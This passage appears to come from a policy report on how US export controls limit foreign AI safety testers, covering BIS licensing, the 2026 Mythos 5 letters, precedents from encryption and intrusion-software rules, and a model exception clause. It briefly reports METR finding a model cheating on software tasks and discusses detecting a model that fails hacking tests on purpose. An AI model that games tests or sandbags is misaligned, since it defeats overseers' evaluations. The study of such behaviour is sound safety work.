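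Defending open publication does not fully answer the case for tighter rules, because people who work side by side also share skills and unfinished ideas that are never published. BIS warns professors to assume that someone will question a Chinese visitor afterward about "anything of potential military value". The Corson study's reassuring finding was about the Soviet Union, which had far fewer ties to American universities than China has now. But a ban based on lists of institutions is a crude response, because it depends on where a person works rather than on what the project could reveal.

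None of these measures changes what section 734.8 excludes from the EAR. The funding rules would not stop a privately funded nonprofit from working with a researcher from a listed university, although export and sanctions rules might still apply. A university group that depends on federal grants has less freedom, and the threat to its funding can matter more than the text of the rule. Peck (2026), in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*, reported that the Pentagon told 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal money. *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026) reported that all 30 complied, taking more than 80 actions to end relationships. As a precaution, they also dropped some partners that were not on the Pentagon's list.

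## Licenses and named exemptions for outside testers

The usual way to get permission for a controlled test is to apply to BIS for an individual license. In June 2026 the Commerce Department also used a faster method, waiving the license requirement for a list of named organizations. No publicly known license requirement now applies to an AI model, so a foreign tester's access depends more on whom developers and the White House let in early.

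### Applying for an individual license

The law firm Shipman & Goodwin's *New Guidance for Foreign Employee Export License Applications* explains that the American organization that intends to release the technology applies for the license. In a safety test, that is normally the developer. A tester can't start the process alone, and the developer can prevent a test it doesn't want by not applying. An American nonprofit that already holds a copy of the weights would apply for its own foreign staff.

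An applicant seeking a license for a foreign person in the United States follows the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024). Each application may name only one person, and BIS returns any that name more. The applicant sends copies of the tester's passport, visa and work authorization, along with a letter explaining the project, a résumé and a plan for keeping the technology from everyone else. BIS asks for a precise purpose and gives "for research purposes" as an example of an inadequate one. A developer might write instead that the tester will measure whether the model can break into a certain type of server without human help.

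BIS also asks for the technology's control list entry. A model that Commerce controls only through a letter has no entry, so the developer would probably use EAR99, the catch-all code for items subject to the EAR but not on the list.

The résumé has to include the tester's place of birth, every citizenship, degrees, jobs, publications and military service, and explain any gaps. Birthplace doesn't determine who is a foreign person, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may consider it when deciding on a license. BIS uses this information to judge whether the tester might divert the technology to someone else. It also considers the reliability of each party and any available intelligence. In the control plan, BIS looks for physical and information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. A large company probably has these already, but a five-person nonprofit may not.

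BIS's general policy is to approve these applications if it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion and the applicant accepts the conditions. The applicant normally has to report each year on the tester's immigration status and employment. The tester promises in writing not to pass the technology on without authorization. The license lapses if the tester's visa or work authorization lapses.

That policy would not help much under a letter like the one Anthropic received on June 12. BIS also considers the licensing policy for the particular item, and section 744.22, one of the letter's two legal grounds, carries a presumption of denial. Applicants must report everything they know about any military-intelligence use, but a developer seeking a license for a British safety tester would have none to report. BIS has not explained what evidence would overcome the presumption.

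### How long a license takes

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 license applications in 2025 and took an average of 62 days, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The average was 60 days in 2024 and 38 days in 2023. BIS described the 2025 pace as well within the 90-day statutory benchmark and said a 43-day government shutdown had slowed reviews. These figures cover all kinds of exports, so an application about an AI model could take more or less time.

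Other departments account for some of the wait. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that BIS may refer an application to other agencies, which have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, the application goes to one interagency committee and, if necessary, to a second. The clock stops while BIS waits for the applicant to answer a question.

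Exporters describe much longer waits. Respondents to CSIS's survey reported average times far above the official 2023 figure, though many deal in semiconductors. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) found that some applications had been pending for one to two years. In a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren cited reports that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely and that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler was slowing applications by reviewing large numbers of documents. The complaints and the official average can both be accurate, because an average for processed applications leaves out those still pending.

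Even the average wait of 62 days is too long for most pre-release testing. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If Anthropic had applied for a license for one foreign tester on June 12 and waited 62 days, it would have had an answer on August 13, more than six weeks after the controls ended. A license makes more sense for a long project, such as a doctoral student's year of work on one model, if the developer knows about the requirement early enough to apply.

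### Exceptions under an is-informed letter

A license exception would avoid the wait, but under a letter based on section 744.22, the Bureau of Industry and Security allows only the exception for official US government use. In a similar rule, the Bureau (2022) describes this exception as covering shipments "consigned to and for the official use of the U.S. Government".

This does very little for safety testing. CAISI's American staff can test a model inside the United States without exporting it, so CAISI would need the exception only for foreign employees or work abroad. An independent evaluator would not qualify merely because the government wanted to read its results. The French and British members of the ten-person nonprofit in the earlier example might have used existing exceptions for nationals of partner countries, but they could not do so under a letter based on section 744.22.

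### The June 26 letter

Commerce restored access for some users by narrowing the license requirement. The exemption for Mythos 5 covered "entities identified in Annex A to this letter and their foreign national employees", as quoted by Axios, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff. Nobody had to submit each employee's résumé or wait for BIS to review it.

Permission therefore depended on the employer. A Chinese engineer at a listed company could use Mythos 5, but a British researcher at an unlisted evaluator needed a license. This made the rule easier to follow, because Anthropic could check an organization against a list without knowing every employee's nationality. Anthropic may not need to rely on a list next time. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company changed its privacy policy during the dispute to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality.

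The word "employees" excludes some researchers, possibly including doctoral students on fellowships, visiting scholars and outside contractors. The table shows how both of Lutnick's letters apply to the ten-person team.

| Team members | Under the June 12 letter | If the nonprofit had been in Annex A |
|---|---|---|
| Five in the US who are citizens, a green-card holder or a refugee | No license needed | No license needed |
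| French and British staff in the US | One application each, with a presumption of denial | Covered as employees |
| Two Chinese students in the US | One application each, with a presumption of denial | Covered only if the nonprofit employs them |
| US citizen in London | An ordinary export license, with a presumption of denial | Probably covered, as part of the listed organization |

Semafor described the listed organizations as including major companies and government agencies. Anthropic, quoted by Mayer Brown, called them US organizations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". None of these accounts names a safety evaluator or a university. The list had more than 100 organizations and could still have included one, but the description suggests the government chose organizations that needed access to protect their own systems, not to test the model.

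An evaluator in the United States with an entirely American staff needed no export license to use Mythos 5. But Anthropic restored the model only to the approved organizations, so such an evaluator still had to be on the list to get access. Commerce published no criteria for joining the list and no way for testers to apply.

The annex stopped serving as an export control on June 30, when Commerce withdrew the license requirement. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Anthropic had reportedly agreed to look for security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity and work with it on future releases. Officials thus kept some influence over access after the requirement ended.

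### Federal review before release

On June 2, ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It lets developers give the government early access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days, so officials can examine the models' hacking abilities and other risks to national security. HSF Kramer notes that the order expressly creates no mandatory license or approval.

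*The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that White House officials reviewed the finished framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on August 3 and 4. The framework includes trusted partners and a classified threshold. Outside testers who cannot see the threshold will struggle to predict which models will go through the review.

CAISI is the most obvious government tester. The Center for AI Safety cites a Financial Times report that CAISI and the National Security Agency would play a major part in setting and monitoring the standards. Anthropic has promised designated government partners early access to its models and their safeguards, computing power, and help from its technical staff. These promises do not cover independent evaluators. A developer could still invite METR or a university group to test during the same 30 days, but the order gives outside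 groups no right to take part.

HSF Kramer doubts that the review is really voluntary, because a developer that refuses it may face sudden export controls. Cooperating offers no guarantee against them either, since Anthropic gave the government a preview of its model before release and still received the June 12 letter. Outside testers therefore can't assume that a model that has gone through federal review will remain free of restrictions.

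### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models on June 26 at the government's request. Semafor called the partners who received access "government-approved", while OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government. Officials could veto a tester if they had to approve each partner. If OpenAI only told them who the partners were, the company still made the choice, though it would have had reason to avoid partners that officials might dislike.

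METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three models, and found that it cheated on software tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same environment. So an independent evaluator could get access to a model with a restricted release and publish an unflattering result. No export license was required, so METR's foreign staff could use the model under export law, but METR still needed OpenAI's cooperation.

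OpenAI called the preview a short-term step and said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". Like Anthropic, it was working with the government on a procedure for future releases.

### Auditors under the White House Accord

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On December 3 they agreed that each would set up its own safety team and engage an outside auditor by December 31, according to a White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post). They also committed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027.

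The agreement could give some outside testers steadier access than an occasional week before a release. But the companies have only promised to hire auditors by the end of the year. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Neither news report mentions any terms for auditors' foreign employees. The Accord's voluntary pledges could not exempt those employees from a license requirement under the EAR, which are binding law. At present, an auditor's French or Chinese employee needs no license to use a model, though an answer containing controlled technology could still require one.

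If Commerce sent another letter like the one on June 12, those employees would have to stop. Because they don't work for the developer, an exemption worded like the one on June 26 would cover them only if the auditor were on the list of approved organizations. An auditing firm formed under British law would itself be a foreign person. Export controls could then bar the auditor a company had hired under its agreement with the White House. Commerce could prevent this by naming the auditors in any future exemption from the start.

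### Vetting and favoritism

Approved lists let developers and officials choose who examines their own work. A developer can leave out a critic, and officials can remove a tester whose findings embarrass them. Lutnick reserved the right to change Annex A at any time, without committing to any criteria. The reported hostility to Moussouris over her politics makes it harder to dismiss the worry that officials would misuse this power. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, adds that companies are becoming gatekeepers to strategically important technology, though their commercial incentives may conflict with the public interest.

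The case for vetting is still strong. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. A malicious tester, or someone who stole an honest tester's account, could use it to attack real systems. Governments may also know things about an applicant that a developer doesn't. Officials suspected that one company Anthropic had added to its Mythos program had ties to China, and Anthropic may not have had access to the intelligence behind that suspicion. Reddie also includes checks on users among the layers of defense that a realistic policy would need.

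These dangers justify asking who testers are, who pays them and whether they can keep a model secure, but not whether their past findings were welcome. Individual licenses are better in this respect because BIS has to judge a stated risk and can't simply leave a critic off a list, though a presumption of denial removes much of this advantage. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that selected testers can remain independent, but it can't show whether anyone more critical was left out.

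A reasonable argument for keeping the names on a list secret is that hackers would like to know which organizations have a powerful hacking model. That argument does not apply to the criteria for being listed, which Commerce could publish. It could also let evaluators apply and privately explain any refusal to the applicant, without announcing whom it had accepted.

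## Writing a safety research exception into the rules

The June 26 exemption covered only the organizations that Commerce chose to name. A license exception would instead set public conditions, and any tester who met them could start work. The EAR already contain exceptions for encryption and for tools for breaking into computers, which researchers also have to handle to find their weaknesses. The controls on both were at first broad enough to catch researchers along with everyone else, and the government took years to narrow them.

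### Encryption

In the early 1990s the State Department treated strong encryption software as a munition, on the same list as missiles. Companies could freely export only weak versions, so Netscape offered one browser to Americans and a less secure one to everyone else. President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department at the end of 1996, but posting encryption source code on the internet still required a license.

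Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, with a paper about it. The State Department told him he needed a license, and in 1995 he sued. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that the rules were a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The judges objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse, that the process had no firm deadline, and that rejected applicants could not go to court. The appeals court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent.

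Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, ran into the same rules with a textbook. Commerce let him export a printed chapter containing encryption code but required a license for the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that the government may have national security reasons to regulate the functions code performs.

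There is a good argument that the First Amendment protects a program that a tester writes to try out jailbreaks. The argument is weaker for a copy of a model's weights, since nobody reads weights to learn the developer's ideas. The procedural complaints in *Bernstein* apply more directly to AI, because Commerce sent the June 12 letter without published criteria or an end date.

The government's encryption rules of January 2000 contained two relevant exceptions. The first let people post encryption source code online if they emailed the government a copy or the web address, without waiting for a reply. Since 2021, BIS has required the email only for nonstandard cryptography. The second let American companies have foreign employees work on encryption without individual licenses, except for nationals of a few heavily sanctioned countries. The current version of this exception, part of License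 Exception ENC, also covers individual contractors and interns.

The exception for published code does little for testers of closed models, because the developers of those models will not publish the weights. The employee exception is a better precedent. It let a Chinese engineer in California work on a technology that the government had recently classed with weapons. It is also broader than the June 26 exemption for "employees", because it includes contractors and interns. But it is meant for companies' internal work, so a doctoral student on a fellowship would not obviously qualify under the same wording.

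### Intrusion software

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control tools for making, delivering or operating "intrusion software", partly to keep spyware away from repressive governments. They defined intrusion software, roughly, as software that evades a computer's defenses to take data or run someone else's instructions. They did not control the software itself, but they did control the technology for developing it, which was the part that worried researchers.

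In May 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) proposed rules to carry out the agreement. ArentFox Schiff's *Tech Industry Objects to Potential BIS Rule Change to Cybersecurity Items* explains that the rules would have required a license for every destination except Canada and substantially narrowed the exceptions. Steptoe's *Proposed Cybersecurity Export Rule* says the burden on companies could be prohibitive.

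Security researchers objected that the proposal would cover their ordinary work. To prove that a flaw is real, a researcher often writes an exploit, a piece of code that takes advantage of it. Under the proposal, explaining the exploit to a software company in Germany, or to a foreign colleague in the same office, could be an export of controlled technology. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licenses. Digital rights groups and independent researchers also filed joint comments, which EFF (2015) published. That September, HP dropped out of a hacking contest in Tokyo because licenses under the Wassenaar controls were hard to get.

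BIS never finalized the proposal, and the United States went back to the other Wassenaar members to renegotiate. Katie Moussouris, who would later review Amazon's report on Fable 5, advised the American delegation. In December 2017 the members excluded two activities from the technology controls. "Vulnerability disclosure" means finding a flaw and discussing it with the people responsible for fixing it. "Cyber incident response" means exchanging necessary information about an attack with the people responsible for dealing with it.

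This exclusion depends on what someone does, regardless of their nationality or employer. It covers a student who reports a flaw to a Chinese software company, but not a famous laboratory that sells the same information to a spyware firm. The exclusion has a gap, however, because it covers technology but not the controlled software tools a researcher might want to send with it.

### License Exception ACE

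The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted the controls in October 2021, together with a license exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). According to WorldECR (2022), it justified the controls on the grounds that the tools could be used for surveillance, espionage and attacks on networks. After public comment, BIS made final changes to the exception in *Information Security Controls* (2022).

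How ACE applies depends on where recipients are and whether they work for a government. The table shows how the text in eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* applies to an American company that wants to share a controlled tool for operating intrusion software.

| Recipient | Does ACE allow it? |
|---|---|
| Private security firm in Germany | Yes |
| UK government agency | Yes |
| Chinese engineer at a private company in California | Yes, unless she acts for the Chinese government |
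| Private security firm in Shanghai | Only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response |
| Privately owned bank in Shanghai | Yes |
| Government research institute in China | No |
| Iranian citizen on a student visa in Boston | No |

The Chinese engineer's case is the most useful for AI testing. Exceptions for nationals of partner countries do not help her, but ACE expressly permits deemed exports to people from countries whose private firms could not ordinarily receive the tool. BIS evidently trusted someone working in the United States more than a company in Shanghai.

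Even the recipients marked "yes" lose the exception if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a computer system without its owner's permission. BIS later added the same condition to the encryption exception. *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (Soliman, De and Nadadur, 2022) describes that change as closing a potential loophole. The condition suits AI testing well because it distinguishes testers who have a model attack a practice server with the owner's permission from those who point it at a stranger's website without permission.

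ACE has two serious weaknesses as a template for a safety research exception. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) calls it so dependent on the facts of each case that it is useful for only a narrow set of transactions. A small evaluator without an export lawyer would struggle with its overlapping country groups and exceptions to exceptions. ACE also covers only certain listed cybersecurity items, so it would not let a developer share a restricted AI model. At most, it might cover an exploit the model wrote during a test.

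### Proposals for AI testers

In October 2025, OpenAI asked the White House science office for an export exemption for AI safety work. The letter, from the company's global affairs chief, proposed that BIS and the State Department give general authorizations for exports and deemed exports in this work (Lehane, 2025). The authorizations would cover chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and "other sensitive domains", and companies would have to use vetted personnel. The request was for "US companies", so an independent nonprofit would want wording that clearly includes it.

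*How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) makes a more detailed proposal. It calls for an exception in the EAR and a matching exemption in the State Department's arms rules, so that approved organizations can run biosecurity tests with foreign specialists. Possible conditions include staff screening, security protocols, records that the government can inspect, periodic audits, and a limit to people from low-risk countries, which would exclude most Chinese researchers.

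Bloomfield and colleagues also ask BIS to clarify how the EAR's ban on services that an American knows "may assist or benefit" biological weapons development applies to testers. A tester who gets a model to describe how to modify a dangerous pathogen could worry about breaking that rule, even if the purpose is to stop the model from doing it again. They think honest testing does not break the rule, but want BIS to confirm this in guidance. Neither agency appears to have adopted the proposed exceptions. After the June order, Just Security still expected developers to apply for individual licenses in the hard cases.

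Other proposals deal with a developer's power to ban or sue a tester. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) report that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. They ask developers for a legal safe harbor, which would promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules, and a technical safe harbor, which would protect those people's accounts. Universities or nonprofits could approve the accounts to keep companies from favoring researchers they liked. In a June 2024 proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre asked Congress to write a safe harbor into a bill on research access to online platforms. That Congress ended without passing the bill.

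HackerOne (2026) launched a voluntary version of such an exception in January. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to relax some terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else makes a claim against them. The promise covers only systems the company owns or controls. CyberScoop compares it to the Justice Department's 2022 policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal computer crime law.

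Researchers have had less success under copyright law. In 2024, the Librarian of Congress refused to exempt AI researchers from the ban on circumventing digital locks, although the Law360 article *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* notes that another federal agency supported an exemption. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* describes a clarification issued with the refusal as helpful because it indicates that the researchers' techniques do not violate the ban. For the next round, now under way, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* sets December 7, 2026, as the deadline for the first comments on ten groups of proposed exemptions.

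None of these safe harbors gives anyone an export license, because a developer can promise not to sue a French tester but cannot waive the government's rules. An export exception would let the developer admit the tester but would not require it to.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July, would require the very largest developers to hire independent verifiers, licensed by the Commerce Department, and give them access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need. Capitol Releases describes the bill as an updated part of an earlier draft, with sharper provisions on audits. The bill will expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes it. A right of access would also need to fit with the export rules. Otherwise, a verifier could have the right to see a model but still have to keep its foreign staff away from it.

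### Choosing whom and what to cover

An exception based on the researcher's employer is easy to administer, since a developer can check whether an organization qualifies, but it can leave out students and independent researchers. An exception based on the activity covers them, but the developer then has to judge whether someone's stated purpose is true.

Screening each person is more precise than rejecting people for their nationality alone. Section 126.18 of the State Department's arms rules lets certain organizations do this by checking employees for travel, business ties and contacts that suggest a risk of diversion. Those contacts can include ordinary citizens of the country in question. A literal version of this test would be little better than a ban for a Chinese student who calls her parents every week. A fairer test would look for military or intelligence ties and for financial pressure.

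Deeper access should require more checking. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) matches six kinds of access against seven security risks, including theft of the model, stolen passwords and access that continues after a test has ended. It recommends giving each tester only the access the work requires, for a limited time. Just Security similarly suggests light screening for most of a developer's employees and the strictest checks for those who could move weights or disable safeguards.

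These approaches work best together. A rule can define the exception by activity, let the organization take responsibility for the tester, and use the depth of access to determine whether the tester needs individual review.

An exception also has to protect the right to publish, or testers could gain access to a model but lose the fundamental research exclusion for their results. It should specify whether delaying publication while the developer fixes a flaw affects the exclusion.

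### A model clause

The following clause is an illustration. It is not a quotation from any bill or regulation.

1. A developer may let a foreign person in the United States, or any person in a country not under a US arms embargo, test a controlled AI model without an individual license. This permission includes controlled technology in answers that the test plan calls for.
2. The tester must follow a written plan, accepted by the developer, for measuring the model's capabilities, behavior or safeguards. Nobody may use the results to train a competing model.
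3. The tester must work or study at an organization that BIS has registered. BIS must decide within 30 days and may consider only the organization's ownership, funding, security and ability to do the work. It may not consider whether past findings were favorable.
4. The weights must stay on the developer's servers. Before using a model without safeguards or reading its raw internal activity, a tester must pass a government check for foreign military or intelligence ties. A successful check lasts two years.
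5. The exception excludes anyone acting for the government of a country under a US arms embargo, and the nationals whom License Exception ACE excludes.
6. The developer must keep logs for five years. The tester's organization must report suspected theft or misuse to the developer and BIS within 72 hours.
7. The organization may publish its findings, apart from controlled weapons instructions. The developer may remove only confidential information that it supplied, and may ask for up to 90 days to repair a flaw. These limits do not end the fundamental research exclusion for the other findings.
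8. BIS must give 30 days' notice and reasons before ending a registration or the exception. It may suspend access immediately, for up to 14 days, if it has specific evidence of diversion.
9. The exception applies even when BIS controls a model by letter, including a letter under section 744.22.

Without its last paragraph, the clause would have been useless in June. BIS would also have to amend section 744.22, which now rules out nearly every exception. The clause cannot authorize anything under the State Department's arms rules, so tests likely to produce controlled military information would still need a separate exemption.

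### Three applicants

Five members of the ten-person nonprofit from the earlier examples need permission: a French and a British employee, two Chinese students, and an American in London. Once BIS registers the nonprofit, all five can use the ordinary API, and the students do not have to be employees. Each needs a personal check to use the model without its safeguards. If they completed the checks a month earlier for another model, they can join a one-week test on its first day.

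Even with the clause, the five would still need individual licenses for the copy of the weights that the developer offered the nonprofit in the original example, so the team would probably work on the developer's servers instead. This would prevent some kinds of experiment, but it would let all ten members take part.

A Brazilian doctoral student in Texas, funded by a fellowship, wants to study why a model's safeguards fail. She qualifies through her university, which registers once for all its researchers. If she finds a jailbreak, the developer can ask her to delay publication for up to 90 days, but she can discuss it with other foreign students in her group during that time. She could also qualify at a university in São Paulo if BIS registered it.

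The student's harder problem is getting a developer to accept her test plan. Longpre and colleagues describe a widespread impression that knowing someone at a company helps researchers get access. The clause does not address this. She would benefit more if a developer let universities approve accounts, or if a law required access.

Two American citizens could set up an AI testing laboratory in Delaware as a front company, secretly funded by a foreign intelligence service. They could hire a few foreign engineers and submit a plausible plan. BIS may discover the source of the money when it examines the laboratory's ownership and funding, or an engineer may fail the personal check, but a careful front company could pass both.

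If it did, it would have access to the model but not the weights. The developer might notice from its logs that the laboratory was searching for flaws in real power stations instead of running the agreed tests, but by then it might already have found some. The check on funding and the limits on access make this less likely and less damaging but don't rule it out.

The alternative also has a large gap. Because the front company and its directors are American, the directors could run the model themselves in the United States without an export license, even under the June 12 letter. A developer that relied only on nationality checks would give the front company access and refuse AISI.

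### Objections

Diversion can involve knowledge as well as files. A tester may leave with a detailed understanding of how to defeat a model's safeguards, and will still have it after losing access. That is a good reason to check people before they get deep access, but a weaker reason to exclude foreign persons as a group, since an American tester can sell the same knowledge. BIS could also keep its power to refuse someone when it has specific evidence of risk.

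Developers themselves could misuse the exception. A company short of engineers could call ordinary product work "safety testing" so that its foreign staff could keep doing it while a license requirement was in force. Some work serves both purposes. For example, a test that shows a model is weak at hacking can help the company improve that skill. The written plan and logs would let BIS compare what the company promised with what it did. The exception should also cover only measurement and the repair of safeguards, because a general permission for "safety work" would be hard to police.

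Vetting takes money and time, though the number of cases should be manageable. If 20 evaluation organizations each had five people who needed permission, individual licensing would mean 100 applications, or about 0.3 percent of the 30,500 that BIS processed in 2025. Registration would replace these with 20 organizational reviews, plus personal checks for those who wanted deep access. Finding officials who can tell a sensible AI test from a pretext within 30 days would be harder. CAISI has people with that knowledge, but BIS would need to secure their time.

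Just Security notes that a California law on investigative reports gives employees the right to be notified of a report and to receive a copy, which can make private counterintelligence checks impractical. A June presidential memorandum listed help with personnel vetting among the ways security agencies could cooperate with AI companies. Extending that help to evaluators would keep sensitive intelligence inside the government and spare small nonprofits the expense. It would also give officials another way to exclude critics, so a tester who is refused should be able to appeal to someone outside the office that made the decision.

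### Statute, rule or letter

| | Statute | BIS rule | Company-specific letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow, because Congress must pass it | Faster, because BIS can act without prior public comment | Fastest |
| Who benefits | Anyone who meets the conditions | Anyone who meets the conditions | People or organizations that Commerce chooses |
| Protection against withdrawal | Strong, because only Congress can repeal it | Limited, because BIS can amend it | Weak, because Commerce can change it |
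| Review by a court | Congress can guarantee it | Limited under present law | Limited under present law |

A BIS rule is the most practical place to begin because BIS already knows how to write license exceptions and can correct mistakes in them, as it did with ACE in 2022. Mayer Brown points out that the June orders do not prevent more tailored controls later. In July, members of Congress asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, whether the administration would issue public, industry-wide rules for evaluating frontier models. He seemed open to the idea, replying, "I think that's going to happen," as quoted by Swift (2026). Such rules would be a natural place for an exception for testers, though Kessler did not promise one.

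The disadvantage of a rule is that BIS could suspend the exception just when testers needed it. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review, so a regulation's promise of 30 days' notice might be hard to enforce. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recommends that Congress let the president restrict dangerous models temporarily, but with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. It warns that an administration could secretly name one political party a trusted partner and leave out the other. The same secrecy could hide the exclusion of a critical evaluator.

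A statute could add the enforceable right to notice and review that a BIS rule lacks, while leaving technical details, such as the depth of access, to BIS. Company-specific letters would still be useful in emergencies. Commerce could state in such a letter that registered testers may continue under the published exception, and give its reasons for suspending any of them.

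## Structured access: testing without handing over the model

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers avoids transferring them, which is the one kind of access that clearly counts as an export. Testers can still do much of what they could do with a copy. How much they can do depends on the interface the developer builds, what it tells them about the model and how long it lets them work.

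### Access, information and time

Charnock and colleagues treat these as three separate choices, since a tester may have extensive access to a model but only three days to use it. They class fine-tuning on the tester's own examples as grey-box model access. White-box access also lets the tester read and change all of the model's internal activity, and choose the formula used to score its answers during fine-tuning.

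Information covers the training data, the settings and tools of the released product, the company's own test results, and the safeguards. It can help testers interpret their results. For example, if a model doesn't answer a biology question, a tester who has read the company's standing instructions to the model can better tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is following a rule. Companies can also share as little as an assurance, as OpenAI once did when it told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

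Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research and AISI had at most about a quarter of that time to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers with three weeks or less mostly run existing tests and find obvious flaws, because they don't have time to design new tests or repeat the ones that failed. During a longer test, however, the company may keep changing the model, so the version it releases may differ from the one the testers saw.

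Charnock and colleagues combine the three choices into access levels (AL), each of which includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers, with or without safeguards; the model's written reasoning | Basic facts about training and settings; how the safeguards work | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
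| AL2 | Fine-tuning, word probabilities, the safeguards' responses | Detailed settings and the company's test methods | At least 20 business days | Models with a large gain in ability |
| AL3 | Reading and changing internal activity | Full internal test reports and the makeup of the training data | More than 20 business days | Release decisions that depend on the test |

They think companies could provide AL2 today. AL3 was still experimental when they wrote in January 2026, because no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

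One kind of access can't fully replace another. A hidden backdoor, for example, may be very hard to find through prompts alone, even for a tester who has the entire training dataset. But a company that worries about its secrets can compensate a little for sharing fewer documents by offering deeper model access. Export controls also encourage this approach. Unlike a test score, an unpublished account of how a company prepares its training data comes close to the EAR's definition of technology, because a rival could use it to develop a model. A foreign tester may therefore find it easier to get word probabilities than the document that explains them.

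### What can go wrong

Hurel and colleagues studied the subject from a security perspective, through workshops in late 2025 and consultations that involved 39 experts. Google, which as a developer has an interest in strict controls, supported the project, but evaluators also took part.

They find that risk increases gradually as a tester moves from black-box to white-box access. Even ordinary prompts can help someone distill a model, and a stolen password or forgotten account makes every other risk worse. They conclude that companies should match protections to each test rather than impose a blanket restriction. They describe technical, procedural and contractual controls, and assign each to the developer, the evaluator or both.

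Meta's release of LLaMA is a good argument for keeping weights in one place. In February 2023 Meta gave the model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including the weights, soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Meta could not take it back, whereas a company that provides access through an API can close an account it finds being misused.

Hurel and colleagues borrow the three access levels but define the highest one differently. Their AL3 includes the weights themselves, while Charnock and colleagues' version includes internal activity but no copy of the weights. Under export law, access to the weights is a clear case, while access to internal activity alone is contested, so a contract for "AL3 access" should specify which definition applies.

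The paper, published in May 2026, concentrates on people who steal or mishandle a model. It mentions only briefly that a model may misbehave on its own, as one did at AISI two months later.

### Four ways to arrange a test

Suppose a model fails 40 of 100 hacking exercises, and a tester wants to know whether it lacks the skill or failed on purpose. Suppose also that BIS requires a license to give the model, or the unpublished technology behind it, to any foreign person or country.

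A tester using an API with the safeguards removed works from her own office and sees the model's answers, and perhaps its written reasoning. If the reasoning mentions that an exercise looks like a test, that is a clue that the model's failures may understate its ability. Otherwise she has to repeat the exercises in case the model eventually succeeds. A model that solves an exercise 1 percent of the time has a 39 percent chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), and she would need about 300 attempts to raise that chance to 95 percent. If the API also returned word probabilities, she could read the 1 percent directly for questions with short answers, but they help much less with an exercise that takes hundreds of steps.

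This is the cheapest of the four designs, though the developer has to protect an interface that criminals would want to use. It is also among the least likely to require a license. Using the API, with or without safeguards, probably does not release the model, although a particular answer may contain controlled technology. Providing word probabilities slightly increases the licensing risk, because a tester can use them to work out some details of the model's design.

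A tester working on the developer's premises uses a company computer and can read internal reports, look through code and question engineers. She could check how earlier versions of the model did on the same 40 exercises during training. If one of them solved most of the 40, the final model can probably do so too. She can also study things that an API doesn't show, such as whether the company would notice if the model misbehaved.

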